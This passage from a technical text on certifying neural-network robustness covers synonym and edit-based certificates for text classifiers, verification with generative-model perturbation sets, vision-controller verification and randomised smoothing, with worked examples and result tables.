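A word edit replaces one word with another, whereas a pixel can change by any small amount. The perturbation set of a sentence is therefore finite, but it is usually too large to run the network on every member. Ten words with five options each, counting the original word, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sentences. At a thousand sentences per second, checking them all takes almost three hours. Longer texts have far too many versions to check. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues counted the versions of IMDB film reviews and found a median of 10³¹ per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

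A network looks up each word's vector in a table. A verifier can enclose the vectors of the permitted words at each position and pass the enclosure to the usual methods. In a linear function of the vectors, each position contributes separately, so the lowest value over all 9.8 million sentences is the sum of the lowest contributions from each position, and finding it takes only 50 evaluations. The verifier loses precision later, when nonlinear operations combine several words.

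### Boxes around synonyms

Jia and colleagues drew the permitted substitutes for each word from its eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps words of opposite meaning apart. At test time, they used a language model to remove substitutes that made the text much less probable. They put a box around the vectors of the remaining words at each position and used interval arithmetic for the rest of the network.

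A simpler method is to give all synonyms the same vector, so that replacing one with another has no effect. This also gives the same vector to words with different meanings, because a synonym of a synonym need not be a synonym. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by chains of synonyms, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

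The boxes can be loose: two synonyms with the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the unit square from the earlier examples, but only two of its points are words. Jia and colleagues reduced this looseness by training an extra layer that transforms each word's vector before the verifier builds the box. Training on interval bounds encourages the layer to arrange synonyms so that a box fits them closely. In variants where the box did not benefit from this layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development set.

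With the layer, the best network reached a certified accuracy of 74.2 per cent on 1,000 random IMDB test reviews. An attack that searched for harmful substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0 per cent, so the certified accuracy was nearly as high as it could be. The same architecture with ordinary training fell to 7.9 per cent under attack, and adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised this to 35.2 per cent. The certified network was less accurate on unchanged reviews, at 81 per cent compared with 89 per cent. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

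### Limiting the number of replacements

These certificates allow every word to change at once, which is often more than an attacker would do. If at most two of the ten words may change, there are 761 sentences (1 + 40 + 720) instead of 9.8 million. As with few-pixel changes, a box cannot represent this limit.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, enclosed the vectors of the edited sentences in a convex hull. Let x be the list of vectors for the original sentence and d₁, …, d_M the changes that single replacements make to it. For one replacement, the tightest convex enclosure is the hull of x and the points x + dₘ. For up to δ replacements, they stretched this hull away from x by a factor of δ, so its corners are x and the points x + δdₘ.

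The stretched hull contains every permitted sentence. For δ = 2, a sentence with the changes d₁ and d₂ is the midpoint of two corners:

x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂).

The same averaging works for any δ, and a sentence with fewer changes lies between x and such an average.

The stretched hull also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence. At its corners, the change from a single replacement is multiplied by δ, so the hull's bound on a linear function can be looser than the bound used for few-pixel changes, which sums the largest effects.

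The verifier passes each corner of the hull through the network's first layer and records the lowest and highest value of every neuron. It uses ordinary intervals for the later layers, so it uses the limit on replacements only to compute the first layer's bounds. The number of corners depends on M but not on δ.

Huang and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), allowing up to three synonym substitutions or three typos that replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. Each sentence had at most 1.4 million versions, few enough to check exhaustively. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the test set. The last column counts only sentences that the network classifies correctly in every version.

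| Edits | Training | Unchanged text | Under attack | Every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | on attacks | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| | on interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Synonyms | ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | on attacks | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| | on interval bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The attack was HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacements. The exhaustive check showed that the network trained on attacks was far less robust to typos than the one trained on interval bounds, although it had looked slightly more robust when tested with HotFlip alone. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned one network's verdict from negative to positive.

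All the networks were shallow, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirms this for BERT, a pretrained transformer, on which interval bounds were too loose to be usable.

### Rules for edits that change the length

Deleting a word moves all later words forward by one position. The box for each position then has to cover both the original word and the one after it, and the number of positions is no longer fixed.

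*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduced a language for describing word and character edits as rules. Each rule has a pattern, its possible replacements and a limit on how many times it may apply. For example, a rule that deletes words such as "at" and "are", with a limit of one, can turn "They are at school" into "They at school" or "They are school". Other rules can duplicate words, swap letters or insert synonyms. Rules apply only to separate parts of the original text, so if one rule replaces "nice" with "pleasant", another that swaps adjacent vowels cannot then swap the "ea" in "pleasant".

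The training method A3T divides the edit rules into two groups. It searches for harmful examples of some edits, such as deletions, and encloses the others, such as synonym replacements, in intervals. The search may miss the worst case, so A3T can make a network more robust but cannot certify its robustness.

A year later, the same researchers added certification with ARC (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*). An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time and, after each word, updates its state, a vector that summarises the text so far. Many edited versions of a text begin with the same words, so ARC computes the state after those words only once. It also merges states by keeping one box for each combination of position in the original text and number of edits so far. Each box encloses the states of all edited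 versions that match that combination.

For example, two rules can edit the text "to the movie", and each may apply once. The first deletes "to" or "the", and the second replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". The table shows which beginnings each box covers.

| Original words read | No edits | One deletion | One replacement | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | to | (empty) | none | none |
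| to the | to the | the; to | none | none |
| to the movie | to the movie | the movie; to movie | to the film; to the movies | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

ARC fills the last cell with one state update, using the box for "the; to" from the row above and a box around the vectors of "film" and "movies". ARC needs seven updates in total, compared with 21 for reading all nine final versions separately. For n rules with limits δ₁, …, δₙ, the number of updates grows in proportion to the text length times n · δ₁ · … · δₙ, while the number of versions grows much faster.

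Merging loses precision, as joining boxes usually does, so ARC works best on networks trained on its own bounds. The next table shows results on SST2, a two-class version of the SST data, where each of two rules could apply up to twice. Figures are percentages of the test set, and the last column again comes from checking every edited version of each input.

| Permitted edits | Network and training | Unchanged text | Certified | Every version correct |
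|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete common words, replace synonyms | LSTM, ordinary | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 |
| | Convolutional, A3T | 80.2 | not possible | 70.2 |
| | LSTM, ARC | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Duplicate words, replace synonyms | LSTM, ordinary | 84.6 | 0.5 | 55.1 |
| | Convolutional, A3T | 79.9 | not possible | 57.7 |
| | LSTM, ARC | 80.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 |

The ordinarily trained network was robust on more than half of the sentences, but ARC could prove this for almost none of them. For the network trained to withstand duplications and synonyms, Zhang and colleagues also raised both limits from one to five. Certified accuracy fell from 63.7 to 41.7 per cent, and the largest perturbation set grew to about 10¹⁰ sentences. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average.

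Tracking the number of edits also helped when synonym replacement was the only edit allowed. On IMDB, an LSTM trained by the method of Jia and colleagues, which allows every word to change, had a certified accuracy of 64.8 per cent against two replacements. An LSTM trained with ARC for exactly two replacements reached 71.0 per cent. It was also more accurate on unchanged reviews, at 86.3 per cent compared with 76.8 per cent.

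### Certificates for a number of character edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. It doesn't depend on which keys are close together or which words are synonyms, so even a single edit allows many versions of a text. In the tests in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), a text could have up to 85,686 such versions. A box is useless here because, if any character can replace any other, the box around the character vectors contains every text of the same length.

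LipsLev adapts the Lipschitz certificates used for l2 balls. It bounds how much one edit can change the margin between two classes. This requires a measure of distance that also works inside the network, where the characters have become vectors. Comparing the vectors position by position would not work, because inserting a "c" at the front of "art" changes the character at every position.

LipsLev uses the ERP distance, which is the smallest total over all ways of aligning two sequences of vectors. In an alignment, each pair of vectors adds the length of their difference, and each unpaired vector adds its own length. If each character is a vector with one 1 and zeros elsewhere, and length is the largest absolute entry, every edit adds 1 and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

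Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove a bound for convolutional networks that add up the outputs at all positions before the final layer. One edit changes the margin by at most G, the product of these factors:

- for the character vectors, the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater
- for each convolutional layer, the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position that the layer's window covers
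- for the final layer, the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

Suppose the network has one convolutional layer and these factors are 1.5, 0.6 and 2, so G is 1.8. If the margin is 4, two edits can lower it by at most 3.6, so the network is robust to any two edits. Three edits could lower it by 5.4, so the method can't prove whether the network is robust to them. The calculation needs only one run of the network. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps G at or below 1.

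The table gives percentages of the first 1,000 test texts, or of 50 texts for Fake-News. For each dataset, it shows the version of LipsLev that certified the most texts against two edits. "Exact" is the result of running the network on every text within one edit of the original.

| Dataset | Unchanged text | Exact, 1 edit | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
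|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 69.6 | 61.0 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 52.2 | 6.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

For one edit, the exhaustive check is practical and gives the exact answer. It took 29 seconds per text on AG-News, compared with about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. LipsLev is more useful for two edits, where the exhaustive check timed out and the interval method does not apply. But outside Fake-News, LipsLev certified few texts, far fewer than survived the attack.

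The restriction on G also greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2 validation data, the same small networks reached 86 to 89 per cent with ordinary training and 63 to 67 per cent with the restriction. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 55.7 per cent.

Every network in these tests had a single convolutional layer. Transformers are harder to certify because attention has no global Lipschitz constant and because one typo can change how the tokenizer groups characters into larger units before the network runs. A Lipschitz certificate would need to bound that change too. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still presents LipsLev as the way to obtain Lipschitz certificates for text.

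### Synonyms and attention in transformers

DeepT, the verifier based on multi-norm zonotopes, also certifies transformers against synonym replacement. Bonaert and colleagues say their work is the first to do so for long sequences in which every word may change. They report a high success rate on sequences where checking every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

More recent work on attention has mostly returned to balls around word vectors. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested their adjustable bounds for dot products on networks with one to three attention layers, four attention heads per layer and internal vectors of 256 numbers. They measured certified radii for one word at a time on 60 examples from Yelp reviews and 50 from SST.

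They compared two ways of making the bounds adjustable. The one described earlier averages two known linear bounds. The other starts from a curved lower bound on the product xy and uses its tangent planes. If x and y have ranges with midpoints m₁ and m₂ and half-widths r₁ and r₂, the tangent at the centre gives

xy ≥ m₂x + m₁y − m₁m₂ − r₁r₂.

This holds because the difference between the two sides is (x − m₁)(y − m₂) + r₁r₂, which is never negative. The curved bound is closer to the product, with an average gap of two-thirds of r₁r₂ instead of r₁r₂, but the verifier needs a linear function, and replacing the curve with a tangent loses this advantage. In the experiments, averaging usually did better than the tangent method. On single-layer SST networks, the tangent method certified smaller l2 balls than the older fixed bounds, with an average radius of 0.431 versus 0.466.

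Huang and colleagues report results for one or two changed words. They left out tests with more than three because the certified radii became too small to compare usefully. They also did not test larger pretrained transformers, citing the limits of current verification methods and of their hardware. The largest text transformers in the results discussed so far have 12 layers but use vectors of only 128 numbers, and current language models are many thousands of times larger.

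Insertions and deletions remain difficult to verify for transformers. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that earlier transformer verifiers capture only word substitutions, while ARC handles general edits but only in recurrent networks such as LSTMs. As its title indicates, the paper connects the two architectures by treating a one-layer transformer of the type used in language models as a recurrent network.

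### Balls of vectors and real sentences

Most points in a ball around a word's vector are not words. Even in the vector space that Jia and colleagues used to find synonyms, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no neighbour close enough to count as a substitute. A small ball may therefore contain no word except the original, so the certificate would cover only one real sentence. A ball large enough to include a synonym may also include words with a different meaning, because it extends equally far in every direction.

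For example, let "good" have the vector (0.5, 0.5), "great" (0.9, 0.6) and "awful" (0.2, 0.3). The smallest l-infinity ball around "good" that contains "great" has radius 0.4, so it also contains "awful". The smallest box around "good" and "great" doesn't contain "awful", and its area is one-sixteenth of the ball's. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. In 30 dimensions, a box half as wide as the ball in every direction has less than a billionth of the ball's volume.

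ARC's developers compared both kinds of set on 100 SST2 examples with up to three synonym replacements. POPQORN, an LSTM verifier that accepts only balls, needed a ball large enough to reach the most distant synonym. On a network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22 per cent of the examples and ARC certified 67 per cent, but POPQORN crashed on another 45 per cent. On a network with ordinary training, POPQORN certified 28 per cent and ARC only 5 per cent, because POPQORN's bounds inside the network were tighter. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per example, and ARC took 0.17 seconds. Even a set that fits the synonyms closely is not enough if the verifier's bounds inside the network are too loose.

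Marco Casadio and colleagues build the perturbation set from actual rewordings of a whole sentence. A sentence encoder turns the rewordings into vectors, and a box like those in the safeNLP benchmark encloses them. The box can cover changes in word order and length that a list of synonyms cannot represent.

However, its guarantee applies to vectors rather than sentences. The box may exclude rewordings that nobody generated and include sentences with a different meaning. Developers can estimate both errors by converting more sentences and checking where they land, but this doesn't prove anything about sentences they haven't tried. The verifier also analyses only the classifier that receives the vectors, so the proof doesn't establish that the encoder gives similar sentences similar vectors.

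### Paraphrase and changed context

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that the usual perturbation sets miss much of what people do to mislead. Someone spreading false information may paraphrase a claim, and a small norm ball does not cover paraphrases. Synonym certificates cover some rewordings, and they describe these certificates as a partial answer. But paraphrasing "According to the minister, the report was false" as "The minister denied the report" changes the structure of the sentence as well as its words.

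Changed context is harder still to represent, because the text or image itself may stay the same. Kekatos and colleagues give the examples of a genuine photograph from another event and a real statistic applied to the wrong population. A perturbation function π that takes only the photograph cannot describe a change in its context. Kekatos and colleagues propose defining perturbations over the claim, the evidence and the context together, and finding out whether a verifier can enclose the resulting sets.

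Such a definition would also have to state how the answer should change. Every certificate discussed so far requires the network to give the same answer throughout π(x), but a fact-checking system should change its verdict from true to false if someone attaches a correct unemployment figure to the wrong country.

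## Can a generative model define the set of changes?

A generative model can learn from examples how to make changes that nobody has a formula for, such as showing a photographed face from another angle or covering a street scene in snow. The model is a network G that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image. In many of these models, gradually changing z produces a gradual change in the image that a person can recognise, such as a head turning.

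To define a perturbation set, a developer chooses a simple set Z of latent vectors and lets the generator produce the images:

π(x) = {G(z) : z in Z}.

The generator G then acts as extra layers in front of the classifier f, and the verifier tries to prove that f(G(z)) gives the same class for every z in Z. If Z is a line segment or a box, the verifier can represent it exactly. But G maps Z to a complicated set of images, which may not match the changes that occur in practice.

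### Following a line segment exactly

The simplest choice of Z is the segment between the latent vectors of two images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, a method for following a segment through a piecewise linear network without approximation.

An affine layer maps a segment to another segment, so ExactLine only has to compute the two endpoints. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever a coordinate changes sign. If coordinate i runs from qᵢ to rᵢ along the segment, it equals zero at the fraction

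α = −qᵢ/(rᵢ − qᵢ)

of the way. ExactLine cuts the segment at every such fraction between 0 and 1 and applies the ReLU to the cut points. The result is a chain of segments, and the next layer processes each of them in the same way.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network for loan decisions. From a person's age a and income m, in thousands of dollars, it computes an approval score and a premium:

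score = max(0, −1.7a + m + 3) and premium = max(0, 2a − 1.3m + 3).

Suppose a 20-year-old earns $30,000 and expects a steady rise to $50,000 at age 30. Before the ReLU, the score rises from −1 to 2 over those ten years and the premium falls from 4 to −2. The score crosses zero after one-third of the period, and the premium after two-thirds. After the ReLU, the score is therefore zero until the age of 23 years and 4 months, and the premium is zero from 26 years and 8 months.

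A classifier's margin is linear on each piece of the chain, so its lowest value is at one of the cut points. Checking those points decides whether the network is robust on the whole segment. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, ExactLine found a band of "strong left" advice within a range of distances where the advice was otherwise "weak left". A plot of sampled points had missed this band.

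A network with l ReLU layers of d units each may produce on the order of dˡ pieces. But in practice most ReLUs do not change sign along the segment, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Generators are harder, because a segment that passes through many distinct images bends many times.

### Replacing short pieces with boxes

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) introduced ApproxLine, which gives up some of this exactness to save memory. The paper's main example is a turning head. An encoder network computes latent vectors for a photograph and its mirror image, and a decoder turns the points between them into views from intermediate angles. Any convex set that contains these images also contains a double exposure of the two original views.

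ApproxLine keeps a list of segments and boxes instead of a single convex shape. It processes segments as ExactLine does and boxes with interval arithmetic. When a chain of segments becomes too long, ApproxLine replaces neighbouring short segments with a common box. Each segment or box has a weight equal to the share of the original latent segment that leads to it.

Mirman and colleagues work through a chain with two coordinates and five points:

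(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2).

The four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. In a ReLU layer, the first coordinate changes sign halfway along the first and third segments, so ApproxLine splits both in half. The new chain has seven points:

(1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2).

Its six segments have weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The first five are close together, so ApproxLine replaces them with the box in which the first coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 4.5. The box gets their total weight, 0.6. Two corners describe the box and two endpoints describe the remaining segment, so ApproxLine now stores four points instead of seven.

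A final affine layer computes the scores of two classes. Class 1 has the higher score everywhere in the box, so the network predicts class 1 on at least 0.6 of the latent segment. The remaining segment contains a point where class 1 scores 2.75 and class 2 scores 3. ApproxLine can tighten the bound by cutting this segment where the scores are equal and adding the share on which class 1 has the higher score.

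It cannot divide a box in this way, because the distribution of weight inside the box has been lost. A box counts towards the lower bound only if all of it gives the right class, and towards the upper bound if any of it does. If the lower bound is 1, the network is robust on the whole segment.

These bounds are certain, whereas sampling gives only a confidence interval. But they apply to a point chosen uniformly on the latent segment. Equal steps along that segment may not correspond to equal changes in head angle, so a bound of 0.6 does not mean that the network is right for 60 per cent of head positions.

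### The face experiments

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". The decoder, which produced 64 × 64 pixel images, had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 random pairs of photographs with matching labels, they computed lower and upper bounds on the average share of the latent segment where the detector's answers stayed the same. The bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the calculation took less than 30 seconds.

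The alternatives did much worse within the 60-second limit. The exact calculation often ran out of GPU memory, and sampling at 99.99 per cent confidence often ran out of time. A verifier based on hybrid zonotopes was the fastest but proved nothing. DeepZ and the zonotope method from AI2 needed too much memory for these networks, so Mirman and colleagues tried them on adapted networks for MNIST, where they also proved nothing. The exact calculation succeeded on MNIST but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

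The zonotopes may have failed because of the double exposures or because of their looser bounds inside the network, and the experiments do not separate the two causes.

Mirman and colleagues compared four generative models on one photograph and its mirror image. Even with the worst model, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same at every point between the two views. The others changed somewhere along the way. In another test, they added a moustache to one face by moving its latent vector in the direction that separates faces with moustaches from faces without them. They proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole path. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the path.

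*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) followed this work with GenProve, a verifier that also gives deterministic and probabilistic guarantees.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

A segment describes a single path between two images, but lighting and weather can vary in many ways at once. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning the whole perturbation set from pairs of images, where one is an altered version of the other. They used a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder sees both images and chooses a latent vector, and a decoder g has to reconstruct the altered image from the original and that vector. The training also keeps the latent vectors close to a normal distribution. After rescaling, the learned set is

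π(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}.

Wong and Kolter chose ε as the smallest radius that contains the latent vectors of all altered images in a separate validation set. They then measured how close the resulting perturbation set comes to real altered images that the model had not seen. One test searches the perturbation set for the member nearest to the real image, and a small distance means that the set includes something close to the real change. Another test measures the average distance of random members, and a small distance means that they tend to resemble real changes. The table gives mean squared errors per pixel value.

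| Changes | Nearest member found | Random members |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, geometric changes | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 types of blur, weather and digital corruption | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Photographs of real scenes, 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 |

Wong and Kolter also prove that a sufficiently well-trained model has a small error in both tests. Neither result limits how strange any one member of the set can be. Their example is an error that is zero almost everywhere but has a spike of height a and width 2/a². For a = 100, the average error is at most 0.01 but the maximum is 100.

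The radius determines which changes the set includes. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 5 covers defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but not snow, frost or fog. Wong and Kolter certified classifiers on this set by randomised smoothing in latent space, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. At a radius of 3.9, which covers about half of the corrupted images, their best certified accuracy was 39.4 per cent. At 10.2, which covers three-quarters, they certified nothing. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also relies on random sampling.

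### Verifying both networks together

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replaced the sampling with a deterministic proof. They joined the learned generator to the classifier and used a verifier to check the combined network over the whole latent ball.

The main obstacle was the generator's last layer. Image generators often end with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 sigmoids. ExactLine cannot handle such a layer because a sigmoid, unlike a ReLU, cannot be split exactly into linear pieces.

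Wu and colleagues start by enclosing each sigmoid between two lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they check whether the real network produces it. Suppose that in the counterexample a sigmoid outputs 0.6 for the input 0. The true output is 0.5, so the counterexample is false. They then exclude it by adding an upper bound made of two line pieces that meet at (0, 0.5), and run the verifier again. They refine the bounds only where a false counterexample has appeared.

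On one pair of MNIST networks, the largest certifiable latent radius for shearing averaged 0.104 with linear bounds alone. Splitting the ReLUs into cases raised it to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it further to 0.157. For fog on CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. In both tests, splitting increased the radius more than the new sigmoid refinement did.

The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they certified within 20 minutes per image, for some of the learned changes and three latent radii δ. The classifiers had ordinary training.

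| Dataset and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii do not correspond to a fixed angle or density of fog, because the generator rescales them for every image. They are also small. In the model, each latent number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so a radius of 0.5 covers at most 38 per cent of the generator's distribution, and less if there is more than one latent number.

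Of 500 correctly classified MNIST images, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4 per cent against shearing at δ = 0.1 after ordinary training and 86.6 per cent after training on generated examples. Accuracy on generated images predicted the certified share poorly. Two other training methods gave similar accuracies, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent, but certified shares of 37.0 and 73.8 per cent.

Two other papers choose the latent set in different ways. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su) represents each type of change as a direction in latent space. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) uses an encoder to find the latent set that corresponds to given variations of an input.

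### Generators in place of cameras

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied the idea to vehicles and robots that a neural network steers from camera images. A generator replaces the camera, producing an image for each position of the vehicle. The verifier can then analyze the whole loop from position to image, to steering or braking, to the next position. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides a latent space into convex polytopes and verifies a driving network on them, including for changes in brightness and motion blur. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) covers all latent values but only a random sample of starting positions, so part of its guarantee is statistical.

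Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that the numbers in the latent vector usually have no physical meaning, so developers must choose wide ranges for them. The verifier then has to check far more images than the camera would ever record. Geng and colleagues remove the latent vector, so each position gives exactly one image. This tightens the bounds but leaves out variations in lighting and weather.

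In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep a few latent numbers and tie each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. A box of latent values then corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can name. They tested a car that has to brake before an obstacle, using 32 × 32 pixel images, and divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with an earlier method by Cai and colleagues. Similarity measures how well generated images preserve the structure of unseen frames from a driving simulator, where 1 means identical.

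| Generator | Similarity | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, greyscale | 0.449 | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Older generator, greyscale | 0.449 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New generator, colour | 0.823 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale result required 1,043 GPU-hours and settled every cell. But the older generator reproduces the average brightness of a scene and loses most of its structure, so we can learn little about a real camera from this result. The colour result is less complete but more informative. All but three of its undecided cells had not yet been analysed after 550 GPU-hours. To get this far, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention-based network that estimates distance with a convolutional one that was easier to verify.

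*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from images to interference in wireless systems that compress data with neural networks. Le, Duong and colleagues verified the encoder, the decoder and the network that uses the decoder's output as a single system, and proved 44 per cent of 600 properties.

### When the generator is wrong

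A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator produces from Z. If the generator cannot produce heavy snow, the proof does not apply to heavy snow, even if the generator's developers labelled the set "winter weather". Wu and colleagues call this an obvious limitation, and Akinwande and colleagues note that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

Extra images are less serious, because they only make a proof harder to find. But a generator may also change an image in a way that changes the correct answer. In the moustache experiment, the chosen direction may also add a beard, since many men with moustaches have beards. The detector would then be right to change its answer for "no beard".

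Developers can measure coverage by checking how close the set comes to real altered images, as Wong and Kolter did. The average distance is not enough for a proof, because some images may lie much further from the set. A stronger test would set a limit on the distance and count how many images exceed it. If none of 1,000 independent test images exceeds the limit, developers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of images from the same source would. This estimate does not apply to other sources, such as a different city or camera.

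The verifier could then add a ball of that radius around every generated image, so that the proof covers the real images within the limit. At present, the balls needed are far too large to verify. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average error of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an l2 distance of √(3,072 × 0.005) ≈ 3.9. The largest l2 radius in the SDP-CROWN results for CIFAR-10 was 24/255, or about 0.09.

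Wu and colleagues suggest inspecting counterexamples. If a person sees a normal street sign in the generated image, the classifier is at fault. If the image is nonsense, the generator needs more training data. They also want people to check the generated changes directly, which matters because a successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect. If the generator produces only mild fog, the proof is more likely to succeed, and the result won't show that heavier fog was left out.

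Mirman and colleagues point out that someone who trusts either the generator or the classifier can use the same calculation to check the other. Someone who trusts neither can still check whether the two are consistent. An inconsistency shows that at least one is wrong, but consistency is weak evidence that both are right, because a generator that returned the same face for every latent vector would be perfectly consistent with any classifier.

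For a controller, the generated image may not need to match the real one in every detail. Geng and colleagues train their generator so that the controller reacts to generated images as it does to real ones, and they give more weight to the pixels that affect the controller's actions. This is easier than reproducing every pixel, but it ties the generator to one controller. The training and test images are also the only evidence that the reactions match, so the controller might react differently to a real image outside those sets than to its generated counterpart.

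Formulas have a similar weakness, as we saw with the difference between rotating a photograph and tilting the camera. But an engineer can tell what a rotation formula leaves out by reading it, whereas only testing reveals what a generator misses.

More realistic generators might have fewer gaps, but they are currently more useful for testing than for proofs. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) edits photographs of roads with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps. It links a driving system's errors to the colour of the vehicle in front, including blue, green and teal. Such a search can find failures in realistic scenes, but it checks only the images it generates.

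## When can random sampling replace an abstraction?

Running a network on random inputs normally proves nothing about the inputs that weren't tested. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier so that it adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common class. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often the network outputs each class, whatever the network's internal structure.

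### The vote and the l2 radius

Let f be the network and g the smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + ε),

where each entry of ε comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose that f assigns class A to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns A for every input within the l2 distance

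R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The proof is based on the network that is most vulnerable to a given change among all networks with the same p. This network has a flat boundary between its two classes, perpendicular to the change. Moving the input by r lowers its probability of A from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below R. No method can certify a larger radius from p alone, because this network's answer changes just beyond R.

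A program has to estimate p from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f assigns class A to 900 of 1,000 noisy copies. Then p is at least 0.867 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives an R of 0.5 × 1.11 ≈ 0.56. If p were known to be exactly 0.9, R would be 0.64. To keep the estimate fair, the program first picks class A using a separate, smaller batch of copies.

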